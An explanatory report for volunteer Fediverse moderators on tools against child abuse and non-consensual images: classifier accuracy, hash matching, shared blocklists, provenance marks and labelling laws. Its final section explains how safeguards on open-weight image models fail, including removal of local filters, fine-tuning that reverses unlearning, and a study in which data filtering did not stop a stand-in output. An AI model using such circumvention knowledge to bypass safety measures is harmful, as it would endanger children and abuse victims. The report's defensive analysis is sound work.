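The stricter setting catches only 60% of abuse images, but it flags just one harmless image in 10,000, which spares the volunteer almost all the false alarms.

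The rate for the site with far more abuse comes from a real service. According to the IWF's *Image Intercept*, its tool of the same name checked 12,607,541 images and videos in 2025 and found 16,339 confirmed matches. That is about 130 per 100,000, or 30 times the pilot's rate. The IWF notes that the rate varies with the kind of site, and one of the tool's users is an image host, where strangers upload files. A classifier is therefore likely to be much more useful for an image host than for a choir's Mastodon server.

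The figure for reported images is a guess, but members report images because something looked wrong, so abuse is bound to be more common among them. Checking reported images is probably the best use of a classifier on a small service. It could warn a volunteer before she opens a report and move the most urgent reports to the top. It would miss any abuse that members don't report.

If the server with 80 members received 200 images a day and checked them all, its administrator would get one false alarm a day and one correct flag about every four months. She might well stop reviewing flags before a correct one arrived. She could let the software hide flagged images without reviewing them herself, but then some members would lose harmless pictures, and no one would report the actual abuse images to a hotline.

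### Why classifiers are hard to build and check

Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples and test it on others it hasn't seen. For CSAM, almost nobody may hold the examples. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out who may do what, mainly under US law:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
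| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Companies that find CSAM on their own platforms may sometimes be allowed to extract embeddings from it, which are lists of numbers that summarise an image, and train a detector on those. Other developers need to partner with the police or with a hotline, which can grant secure access for a specific purpose. The police have the widest powers, but Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the money or expertise to build detectors.

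A volunteer who wants to write her own classifier faces the same restrictions as the general public. She could combine two models that can be trained on legal pictures, one that detects nudity and one that estimates age. But both models make mistakes, and the combination is least reliable on harmless pictures of naked children, such as the medical images that Kale and colleagues mention. An age estimator may also misjudge adults who look young, as human reviewers do.

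Checking a finished classifier is just as difficult. There is no public benchmark for comparing products, because holding the test images would be illegal, so buyers have to rely largely on what the seller reports. Accuracy measured on older photographs may not hold for generated images, particularly those from models released after the classifier was trained.

A volunteer can estimate how many false alarms a classifier will raise by running it on a month of ordinary pictures from her own server and counting the flags. She can't legally measure how much abuse it misses.

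Better evidence on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools may be coming. *Coop for Kyodo*, from ROOST, a non-profit that develops free safety software, appears alongside an announcement of independent research on the subject. The research is also meant to produce a practical guide for evaluating the tools. Rebecca Portnoff, who leads it, wrote the 2026 paper with Kale while working at Thorn, a child-protection non-profit that sells detection software. Published methods would help outsiders judge how independent the results are.

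Small services may also struggle to get access to an existing classifier. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, Google offers its Content Safety API classifier to certain partners. An individual who runs a forum without an organisation behind it may not qualify.

### What detectors of AI-made images add

An AI-image detector estimates whether a model produced an image. It can't tell whether the image shows abuse, so it can't replace a CSAM classifier. Most AI-generated images are harmless, and on a forum for digital artists the detector might flag hundreds of legal ones a week.

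For suspected CSAM, the label could even be dangerous. Suppose, again for illustration, that a detector recognises 90% of generated images and mistakes 5% of photographs for generated ones. If 10 images in a batch of 1,000 are generated, close to the 1% share that the hotlines' figures suggest, the detector would correctly label 9 of them and wrongly label about 50 photographs as AI-generated. About 85% of the "AI" labels would be on photographs of real abuse, so a volunteer reassured by the label would usually be wrong.

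Even a correct "AI-generated" label doesn't rule out a real victim, because offenders also use AI to edit existing abuse images. The volunteer can include the detector's result in her report to the hotline, but it shouldn't change how urgently she reports the image.

A detector rarely changes what an administrator should do about images of adults. If a woman complains that someone has posted a fake nude of her, a high score supports her claim. A low score might mean that the detector failed or that the image is a real photograph she never agreed to share. In all these cases, the image is NCII and the administrator should remove it.

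Detectors are more useful for enforcing local rules, such as a photography server's ban on AI images. If a detector is wrong there, someone loses a post and may complain. But detectors are trained on the output of existing models and can become less reliable when new ones appear, so a moderator shouldn't ban a photographer because of one score.

### Matching services and free software

Several organisations offer hash matching, which finds only known images, in a form that a small service doesn't have to build itself.

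Cloudflare, which delivers websites' files through its own network, gives its scanning tool to all its customers for free. Site owners used to need reporting credentials from NCMEC, and INHOPE's *Cloudflare simplifying the fight against CSAM* says this unintentionally limited the tool to US companies. Since February 2025 they have needed only a verified email address, according to Cloudflare's *Fight CSAM More Easily Than Ever* (2025). The tool hashes images as they enter Cloudflare's cache, which stores copies for faster delivery. If it finds a likely match, it blocks the image's web address and emails the site owner.

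Truong reports in *A simpler path to a safer Internet* that monthly adoption rose by 1,600% after the change, to 17 times the earlier rate. Without the starting number, the new rate could be anything from dozens of sites a month to many thousands. The increase does suggest that paperwork had been keeping small sites away.

The tool doesn't send pictures anywhere new if a site already uses Cloudflare, but an administrator who doesn't use Cloudflare would have to route her site's traffic through the company. The tool checks an image only when it enters the cache, so it would probably miss a picture that a Mastodon server has copied but nobody has opened. Blocking an image's address leaves the file on the administrator's disk, and Truong says operators must still report matches themselves.

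The IWF's Image Intercept checks images and videos as people upload them and blocks matches automatically. According to IWF's *Teens face crisis of online sexual exploitation*, funding from Britain's Home Office allowed the IWF to offer the tool free to smaller platforms. The free version covers up to a million checks a month, or about 33,000 a day, more than three times the traffic in the classifier example. The IWF assesses each applicant's eligibility, and its form asks about their company or organisation, which could be awkward for the nearly two-thirds of services in IFTAS's 2026 survey that had no legal organisation.

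When the IWF announced the tool, IFTAS wanted to find out whether it would work with Mastodon and similar software, how much effort it would take and whether its handling of data would suit volunteer servers. Many pictures on a Mastodon server are copies from other servers, and a tool that checks only uploads would miss them. An administrator should ask whether the tool checks these copies before relying on it.

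Small companies can also use some commercial products, though not every volunteer can. The IWF and the security company Cyacomb began a pilot for small platforms in 2024, and IWF's *New pilot shows way for smaller platforms to play big part* (2024) says that the technology matches files without compromising users' privacy. ScotlandIS, a technology trade body, says integration costs "well under £5,000" and takes less than two weeks of full-time work, but these figures come from the seller's side. A volunteer with four free hours a week would need about four months to do two weeks of full-time work.

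People who want to keep images on their own machines can use Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA), free software that Meta (2022) released to help platforms, particularly smaller ones, find copies of terrorist content and other banned material. HMA doesn't give users access to a CSAM hash list, which they must get from a hotline or another provider. Slides by ROOST list lengthy approval processes among the obstacles platforms face.

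ROOST also acquired a review system called Coop, connected it to HMA and released it as free software. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, an organisation can run the system itself and use it to send reports directly to NCMEC. Flagged posts go into queues, and according to ROOST's *Coop*, administrators can control which moderators see each queue, so they could limit who sees suspected CSAM. The direct reporting is most useful in the US, since a volunteer in the UK would normally report to the IWF or the police.

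Somebody has to install and maintain such a system. According to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*, ROOST took over the regular help sessions for HMA users in June 2025, which should make installation easier. But as of May 2026, ROOST had not yet hired full-time engineers for its own development team and relied on community contributions. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* cites a serious flaw in log4j, widely used free software, as a warning about how much can depend on a few developers.

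Some people worry that making safety software open helps offenders study it. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* compares open safety software to open-source tools in computer security, which companies first found counterintuitive but later benefited from because more people could find and fix mistakes. The comparison works well for HMA, whose code contains no list of images, but less well for a classifier, because anyone with a copy could study its decisions.

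Individual developers also write scanners. For example, *mjolnir hma test* is an adapted moderation program for Matrix, a network of independently run chat servers. It uses HMA to check uploaded images, videos and other files, though an administrator would still need a hash list. The developer describes it as "enterprise-ready", but an administrator should test such a program on harmless files first and find out who will fix it when it breaks.

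| Tool | Cost | Who can use it | Where the images go | Who handles the matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's scanner | Free | Cloudflare customers | Through Cloudflare's network, as before | Cloudflare blocks the address; the site owner does the rest |
| Image Intercept | Free up to 1 million checks a month | Smaller services the IWF approves | IFTAS was still examining data handling in 2025 | The tool blocks the upload; the operator does the rest |
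| HMA | Free, plus a server to run it | Anyone, but hash lists need approval | They can stay on the operator's machine | The operator |
| Coop | Free, plus a server to run it | Anyone, but hash lists need approval | They can stay on the operator's machine, unless it uses outside classifiers | The operator's own moderators |
| Scanners by individual developers | Usually free, plus a server | Anyone able to install them, with a hash list | Depends on the program | The operator |

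Unlike IFTAS's pilot, these tools automate the search but leave volunteers with much of the work that follows.

### Blocking the source

A shared blocklist is a list of servers, so it works on generated images as well as photographs. If an administrator blocks a server that tolerates abuse material, even its newest images won't reach her members, and neither she nor any software has to assess them.

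In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 (20.1%) published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Of the 169, about 70% mentioned spam and 33.7% mentioned child abuse material. The other 1,638 servers gave no public reasons, and some administrators may have copied their reasons from a list, so these figures don't establish that a third of Mastodon servers have dealt with child abuse material. Small servers were the least likely to publish their blocklists, with 13.9% of those with 10 to 24 users doing so, compared with 45.3% of those with 1,000 or more.

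Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, almost all of them moderators. They agreed that blocking a server that allows CSAM is an easy decision, but differed over how much to rely on other people's blocklists. One argued that temporarily losing some contact through a mistaken block is far less serious than letting harassment in. Another didn't want to apply someone else's moral judgement to a whole community. A third, who ran a small server, valued automatic updates because the team had no time to make them by hand.

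Administrators have more reason to rely on a blocklist for abuse material than for most other content. There is little disagreement about blocking a server that welcomes it, and an administrator who checks for herself may have to look at the images. Rude jokes and political arguments are safe to check, and opinions about them differ, so she has more reason to decide those cases herself.

Blocklists differ in how they are made. IFTAS publishes a "Do Not Interact" list that its own reviewers compile, a list of abandoned servers and spammers, and a consensus list. For the consensus list, IFTAS monitors which domains are blocked by servers that together host more than half of all known Mastodon accounts. The list has three versions, for domains blocked by at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the monitored servers, according to IFTAS's *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition* (2026). A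 new server won't appear on any version until enough monitored servers have blocked it, even if its owner set it up to share abuse images.

### Gehl's critique and the list makers' replies

Gehl (2025), in *Fediverse Blocklists*, identifies three problems with any such blocklist. It doesn't contain the reasons for its entries, it allows only "on" or "off", and it can keep growing as people copy it. Gehl, who runs a server and interviewed the people behind several lists, also thinks lists help communities work out what they consider harmful.

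The makers of these lists address the missing reasons by publishing their criteria separately. IFTAS has a long policy document for its consensus list, which covers the list's likely biases, and it publishes logs of changes. However, Zhang and colleagues found that IFTAS did not disclose how it reached decisions for its "Do Not Interact" list, which matters more for CSAM. Full disclosure would be difficult for that list because the evidence may be illegal to show. A short label for each entry, such as "child abuse material", would still let an administrator keep the blocks with that label and reconsider the rest.

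List makers such as IFTAS offer several levels of agreement so that administrators can choose how cautious to be, but the consensus depends partly on which servers are counted. IFTAS warns that its list doesn't protect LGBTQ people and other marginalised communities, because the large servers it draws on may not block the places that target them. Also, if a monitored server imports the list automatically, its new blocks may look like additional agreement in the next count.

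Appeals are meant to deal with the lists' growth and mistakes. IFTAS reviews requests about one of its lists for free, but they must be in English and come from an email address that the server displays publicly. The maker of another list told Gehl that blocked administrators can drop to a less severe level by making amends with the servers that blocked them, but that few try. Corrections also have to reach the people using the list. Administrators who subscribe to updates can receive removals, but those who downloaded a file a year ago still have its old mistakes.

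Jaz-Michael King, who founded IFTAS, told Gehl that "blocklists are a terrible tool" and compared them to a hammer, but he defended using them because moderators have so few other tools.

### The server seized in November 2026

Services can block a server long before law enforcement acts against it. In November 2026, the FBI reportedly seized the domain of a Mastodon server. According to IFTAS, public registration records show that the domain began pointing to the US government's seizure servers on 18 November, but the server had been one of the most widely blocked long before then. Because 92.6% of the monitored services blocked it, it would have been on all three versions of the consensus list.

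Volunteers had already made the server invisible to members of the services that blocked it, without a court order. IFTAS cites the case as evidence that decentralised moderation works, and it did work for those members.

However, the site stayed online. Its users could still post there, and probably anyone could visit it in a web browser. The 7.4% of monitored services that hadn't blocked it could still receive its posts, though that figure doesn't measure how many people use those services. IFTAS monitors servers with about half of all Mastodon accounts, so blocking may have been less common among other servers, many of which are small.

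A block also doesn't inform the police or a hotline. If every administrator had blocked the server without reporting it, it would have been isolated but kept running, so an administrator who blocks a server because of CSAM should also report what she found. Seizing the domain closes that address, but it doesn't delete the copies of pictures that other servers have stored, and the site's users can open accounts elsewhere. On the morning after a seizure, an administrator might check her reports for new accounts that behave like the old ones.

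### Objections about privacy and central control

Members of small servers often chose them to get away from large companies, and may object to software that sends their pictures to one. Global Child Exploitation Policy recounts that Apple also faced criticism when it planned to use a perceptual hash it had developed, and then abandoned the plan.

Defenders of scanning can reasonably reply that public posts in the Fediverse have no such privacy to lose, since they may already be on hundreds of servers. This argument is weak for direct messages and posts limited to approved followers, but exempting them would protect anyone who uses them to sell abuse material. Administrators have to decide whether to scan these private posts, and they should tell members which posts the software checks and who receives the data.

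If an administrator runs HMA on her own machine, no outside company needs to see the pictures, which removes much of the problem. Some people may still be put off because Meta wrote it. Of the 169 servers with public explanations for their blocks, 40 listed Facebook or Meta as a reason. But the code is free, and a server can run it without connecting to Meta's social networks. Running HMA this way is more work for the administrator.

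Shared lists also raise the worry that a handful of people will decide who can take part in the network. Gehl reports King's reply that anyone who dislikes IFTAS's lists needn't use them, and that IFTAS wants many sources of advice rather than one. This answers an administrator deciding whether to adopt a list, but it does little for one whose own server is listed, because other people chose to use the list. For her, the appeals process matters more, as does whether list users will override an entry when a member points out a mistake.

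Central services can also disappear or change owners. FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), a conference session announcement, notes that the network around Bluesky, another social media service, still depends on a venture-backed American company for critical moderation functions. The session's topics included how to fund shared moderation and whether public institutions should help.

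IFTAS has had this problem with its consensus list as well as its scanning pilot. In 2026 it began to shut down the list's web service, which it described as broken, but it moved the list into files that administrators can download or subscribe to. It has since combined its main lists into one file. If IFTAS stopped publishing the lists, administrators' copies would keep blocking the same servers but would slowly go out of date.

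## Do provenance marks help moderators?

A provenance mark can show that an AI model made or edited an image, and sometimes which model. This seldom changes what a moderator should do with suspected CSAM, which has to come down either way, but it can help the police work out whether a child needs protection. However, most generated abuse images that reach a small server probably have no readable mark.

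### Signed metadata

The best-known marks follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. When a participating service generates an image, it writes a record of how the image was made, called a manifest. The service adds an exact hash of the image, signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches it to the file. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a manifest can also list edits, and some cameras write one too. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so.

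Young and colleagues describe three checks that software makes when it reads a provenance mark. It looks for a signed manifest, confirms that the signer is on a trusted list, and hashes the picture again to see whether the result matches the manifest. If someone has altered the picture since it was signed, the hashes differ. Ordinary metadata, such as the date and camera settings in a photograph's Exif fields, has no signature, so anyone can rewrite it.

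A valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't prove that the record is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) also describes faults in the system itself. Adam Horshack, for example, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved reader still showed the signature as valid and another showed it as invalid.

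The marks can also expire. An image from Arizona's secretary of state passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Abuse cases may take longer than a year to reach court, so a mark could expire before then. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence yet. The coalition adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026 but none in its April version.

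### Watermarks

A program adds an invisible watermark by slightly changing a picture's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a matching program, the decoder, can find later. Young and colleagues note that the pattern usually holds information about the picture's origin, or at least a reference number for looking it up. A robust watermark can survive some changes that would destroy attached metadata.

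A moderator can check for a watermark only with the right decoder. Some companies keep theirs for employees, and others share them with selected partners such as journalists or social media platforms. Publishing a decoder would help moderators but could also help people defeat the watermark, so Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards first.

A company can link metadata and watermarks by storing a copy of each manifest and putting its reference number in the watermark. If the metadata is lost, the watermark still leads to the stored copy. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and perceptual hashes, and found that 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin. All 20 required the file to match the signed original exactly.

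A picture that a server has shrunk would therefore fail the test, even if its watermark were readable. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results, and that companies consider giving the weaker ones to forensic investigators. If companies do this, the police could learn something from a shrunken copy that a volunteer's public tool wouldn't show.

### Where the chain breaks on a small server

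Metadata often disappears before a picture reaches a moderator. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that most upload systems strip it. Akkoma, a Fediverse server program, has an upload filter that by default removes all non-essential metadata, probably including C2PA manifests. An earlier version removed only location data, and an administrator can restore that setting.

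Servers have good reason to strip metadata, since a member's holiday photograph can contain the coordinates of their house. But if the server where someone posts an image also removes its provenance manifest, every other server receives a copy without one. The woman with the 80-member server could preserve all the metadata her own members upload and still receive stripped images from other servers.

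Even if the mark survives, a moderator's software probably won't show it. There seems to be no public evidence that Mastodon or similar programs read C2PA manifests or watermarks. Fediverse developers have discussed *FEP-ee3a*, a proposal for servers to exchange camera metadata, but it covers unsigned Exif data and is meant for uses such as finding photographs taken with a particular lens. Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia and a much larger volunteer project, has the same gap. *Display C2PA metadata when available on photos uploaded to Wikimedia Commons*, a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, is listed as open.

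A moderator could check an image by hand with a public provenance reader, but uploading suspected CSAM would send an illegal image to a company. Submitting a link could have the same effect, because the company's tool would have to fetch the picture. A C2PA reader that runs on her own computer avoids this problem, but she would have to handle the file again for information that won't change her decision. She should leave the check to the hotline or the police. If the image shows an adult who has complained, she should ask that person before sending it anywhere.

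AI-generated abuse material often has no provenance mark. Young and colleagues warn that malicious images from open-source models won't carry these marks, and Kale and colleagues write that most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from such models.

The absence of a mark is weak evidence that an image is a photograph. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 abuse images are generated and that 2 of those 10 have a readable mark. Of the 998 unmarked images, 8 are generated, so the absence of a mark lowers the chance that an image is generated only from 1% to 0.8%.

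### Four questions a moderator might ask

| Question | What a valid mark can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI make this? | That a model made or edited it | How much is AI, unless the mark records the edits |
| Which model? | Often the company and the model | Which add-on files the user combined with it |
| Is a real person shown? | At most, that someone started from a photograph | Who the person is, and whether the model learned a real face |
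| Is it illegal? | Nothing directly | Age, consent, sexual content and the country's law |

The last two questions matter most for removal, and the mark is least useful for answering them. A picture generated entirely from text can still show a real person if someone has fine-tuned the model on that person's photographs. So a "made from text" mark doesn't prove a poster's claim that the woman in an image is invented. A mark showing that someone edited a photograph would support the woman's complaint, but she doesn't need one, because the US removal duty covers both real and fake images.

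For CSAM, the label makes even less difference, because a moderator should remove and report a realistic abuse image whether or not AI made it. If she keeps one up because it is labeled "AI", she may be leaving illegal material on her server.

A valid provenance mark gives a moderator better grounds than a detector's estimate for removing an image under a local rule, such as a photography forum's ban on AI pictures.

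### Finding a child who may be in danger

Investigators need to know more than moderators do, because they must decide which children to look for. Kale and colleagues explain that generated images make this harder by adding to the material police must search. Partial edits also make it harder, because police may be unable to tell whether an image shows continuing abuse, a victim already found, or a deepfake.

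A hotline might send the police three realistic images, each showing a child nobody recognises. The first has no mark, the second has a manifest recording that a company's model generated it from text, and the third has a manifest recording an AI edit to a photograph. The police have strong reason to search for the child in the edited photograph, since a camera may have recorded real abuse, and they should treat the unmarked image the same way. For the image made from text, they can ask the company which account requested it and what else that person uploaded.

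The police still can't dismiss that image, because its maker may have trained a model on photographs of a child he knows. But the mark gives them a company to contact. Mai and colleagues write that a watermark can also help show that a suspect made an image found on a seized device rather than downloaded it. The watermark shows which model produced the image, and police can combine this with other clues, such as that model being installed on the device.

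Developers can also use the marks to learn which of their models produce abuse images, and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. Kale and colleagues say developers introduced provenance tools partly to help identify victims, but there seems to be no published count of children police have found this way.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding a mark in each image that identifies the user as well as the model, so that investigators can trace misuse. This would give police a more direct lead, but it would also make millions of harmless pictures, including political satire, traceable to the people who made them. It would do little about someone who runs a model at home that adds no such mark.

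### A real victim under an AI label

An AI label can be accurate and still mislead people about a photograph of a real person. In an example from Young and colleagues, someone takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to make one small, unimportant change. The tool accurately records that it edited the picture. A simple provenance reader then labels the picture as AI-generated or modified, without showing that almost all of it is real.

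If a photograph shows a child being abused and an AI edit only changed the colour of a blanket, the abuse still happened. A moderator who takes an "AI" mark to mean that no real child was involved might delete the image without reporting it, or put it at the bottom of the queue, even though the child could still be living with the abuser.

Altered photographs may not be rare among AI-related cases. In NCMEC's 2025 breakdown, reports of users who had used AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file far outnumbered reports of users who had generated or possessed generated material. This is a reason not to assume that an AI-labelled image was generated from scratch.

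A better tool for reading provenance marks would reduce the risk. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of a picture someone edited and, where possible, a small copy of the original. For an abuse image, that copy might give investigators their best view of what the camera recorded. It would also be abuse material, so the tool shouldn't display it to a volunteer. The administrator can help by preserving the file exactly as her server received it, because a screenshot would lose the manifest.

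### Watermarks in models that people download

Some developers build the watermark into an open-weight model's parameters, so the model marks its output without a separate program. Fine-tuning changes those parameters, and researchers disagree about whether the watermark still works afterward.

Mai and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Among the work they cite, Wang, Guo and colleagues designed a watermark in 2025 to withstand fine-tuning, and Qi, Li and colleagues worked in 2026 towards a certified way for owners to recognise their models. But Gao, Zhu and colleagues studied in 2025 how protective marks can fail when people personalise image models. These results are compatible because each concerns particular marks and kinds of training. A watermark that survived its designers' tests may not survive every change users make.

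*AuthenLoRA* (2025) reports that most existing watermarking methods protect the base model, and that the watermark doesn't carry over to images made with an add-on file called a LoRA. The paper proposes training a watermark into the LoRA itself. This could help artists trace copies of their own style files, but someone making a LoRA for abuse has no reason to include a watermark.

Kale and colleagues note that watermarks that better withstand fine-tuning also tend to be easier to copy onto other images. A copied mark could put an AI label on an untouched photograph of a real victim. The AuthenLoRA paper reports that existing techniques often identify unmarked models as marked. Investigators therefore need to know how often a watermark reader is wrong before they use its results to set priorities.

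Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop models that work much worse if someone fine-tunes them to remove the watermark. Even if that succeeds, it will protect only new models, and people can keep using the unmarked ones they have already downloaded.

### Labelling laws

The EU and California both began requiring AI companies to mark generated images on 2 August 2026. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the privacy software company Usercentrics.

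Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act, but according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), they didn't change the substance of these transparency duties. Article 50 has no minimum number of users, and the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover it. A developer who releases an open-weight image generator in the EU may therefore have to mark its output, as far as technically feasible. According to FEDIL, images published before the duty began don't need labels.

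| | EU AI Act | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI providers must mark images | Providers of any size | Those with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users |
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

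According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), California's law requires a hidden mark that identifies the image, names the AI system and its version, and gives the date. Providers must also let users add a visible label, and must offer a free public tool that reads the marks. Each tool only has to recognise its own company's output, so a moderator with an unlabelled picture might have to try several.

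From 1 January 2027, large online platforms in California must look for provenance data in what people post and show users what they find. This rule covers platforms that had more than 2 million unique monthly users over the previous 12 months, far more than a typical Mastodon server has. From the same date, websites that offer AI systems may not knowingly provide systems that don't add the required hidden marks to the content they generate.

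These thresholds may change. Morgan Lewis reported in August 2026 that the legislature was considering SB 1000, which would remove the 1-million-user limit for AI providers, and AB 2713, which would revise the platforms' duties. Companies and operators relying on the current wording would need to check what happened to both bills.

The laws will probably increase the number of marked images from mainstream services, which will help when someone misuses those services. They will help less with people who generate abuse images privately, since those people won't comply with a labelling rule. California requires marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues say no current method can meet that standard against a skilled opponent.

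Apart from the marking rules, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems intended to generate CSAM or NCII, and systems that foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, the day the grace period for marking ended.

### What IFTAS wants from provenance tools

In its 2025 survey report, IFTAS predicted that moderators would need "content provenance frameworks (like C2PA)" to tell human work from machine-made content. IFTAS was concerned that a flood of AI posts could overwhelm volunteers and make people distrust everything they see. It did not propose C2PA as a way to detect CSAM.

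Provenance marks could be of some use to moderators. A server for news photographers could show a badge on pictures that carry a valid camera signature and let members decide how much to trust the rest, so nobody would have to identify every AI image. However, C2PA's guidance describes adoption as opt-in, and most older phones and cameras don't sign their pictures, so a moderator who treated unsigned photographs as suspicious would mostly be suspecting honest members.

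*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that provenance metadata is easy to remove, so discouraging removal would require readers to treat a missing mark as a reason for doubt. That would work only if nearly everyone marked their pictures and many different hosts preserved and read the marks. The paper says this assumes a fairly stable and centralised environment. The Fediverse has thousands of separate servers running different software, and no one can make them all preserve the marks.

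Developers could still improve the software without adding much work for volunteers. When a member uploads a picture, the server could check its C2PA mark before shrinking the image or removing location data, then save the result where only moderators can see it. An administrator reporting the image to a hotline could include that result, even if the published copy no longer had the mark.

Sending the result to other servers would be harder. A receiving administrator would have to trust the sending server's statement, and she can least trust the servers she has most reason to investigate. Each server could instead sign a new manifest for its processed copy, but it would need a certificate that other readers accept, and someone would have to run and pay for that system.

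## Do developers' safeguards cover models run locally?

Most safeguards don't cover models run locally. Prompt filters, account bans and reports to hotlines work only while people use a model on its developer's servers. After someone downloads an open-weight model, the only technical protection left is what the developer built into its weights (its trained parameters). Researchers have found that a modest amount of further training can undo that protection. Models kept on company servers aren't necessarily safe either, because some companies don't use the controls they have.

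### Where each safeguard acts

When people use an image generator through a website, every request passes through the company's machines. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used that control when it released DALL-E 2, an early image generator, in April 2022. OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked finished pictures, required people to register and suspended suspicious accounts. It also kept changing the system as problems came to light. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case of it being used at scale to make intimate images of specific people.

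Four months later, another company released a comparable model with open weights, along with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. None of these proved a substantial barrier. The filter ran on the user's own computer, so users could remove it. Versions of the model that other people had adapted became common tools for making NCII.

Developers can't see how people use downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because those copies can run without contacting them. They therefore have no account to ban and nothing to report to a hotline. They also can't fix flaws in copies people already have, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

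Some safeguards remain in a model when people run it locally. A developer can leave certain images out of the training data, or train a finished model to lose the ability to depict something, which researchers call concept unlearning. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a paper about recognising models specialised for abuse, describes unlearning as the main technique for making open-weight models safer, but cites numerous studies of its weaknesses. Kamachee and colleagues likewise call most current methods brittle. One 2025 method they cite withstood 2,500 steps of training on sexual images (each step is a small adjustment to the weights) and still let the model learn from harmless pictures.

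Licences and access forms apply to the download. Mai and colleagues note that a form can record who obtained a model but can't control what that person does with it. If the person passes the file to a friend, the developer's record no longer shows everyone who has it.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output filters | Hosted service | The user decides whether to run them |
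| Account bans and reports to hotlines | Hosted service | Gone |
| Filtered training data | In the weights | Remains, but further training can restore what the developer left out |
| Safety training and unlearning | In the weights | Remains, but further training can often reverse it |
| Licence | At release | Still binding, but the developer rarely learns of a breach |
| Access form | At release | Identifies the first recipient only |

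### Training a model without pictures of children

A model can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. If that data includes ordinary photographs of children and sexual images of adults, the model might be able to produce abuse material even if the data contains none. Two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, therefore recommend keeping depictions of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content.

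Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing images of children from training data prevents models from generating abuse material in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, which was accepted for a leading computer security conference in 2026. They removed images of children rather than sexual images because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

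The researchers first needed software that could detect children in images. They compared more than 20 methods on hand-labelled images, including age estimators, models that answer questions about a picture, and caption searches for words such as "toddler". The best combination found 93.9% of the images of children, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children, so a developer using it would discard a large amount of harmless data. Commercial developers train on billions of images, and at that scale a detector with the same accuracy would still miss millions of pictures of children.

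The researchers then trained image models from scratch, with and without the filter, on two public datasets. Asking the models for abuse imagery would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see a child. People recruited online judged whether each picture showed a child in glasses.

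Creţu and colleagues measured protection by the smallest number of attempts that would give a user a 95% chance of getting at least one picture showing the stand-in. If a share *r* of a model's pictures shows the stand-in, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
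| Share of child images the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left, estimated | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with prompts the researchers wrote | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with prompts that software improved | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with an unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |

Twelve attempts is a low number. It means that nearly a quarter of the filtered model's pictures still showed a child in glasses.

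The judges were clearly less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed the stand-in, and the children looked about seven years older on average than in the unfiltered models' pictures, typically in their mid-teens. But after the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary images of children, the models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to about three years.

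Filtering also failed to protect particular children. The researchers trained models on a few public photographs of child actors and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models in how well they reproduced each child's likeness. This result is less certain than the others because only five team members judged the pictures, and each model produced only ten per child.

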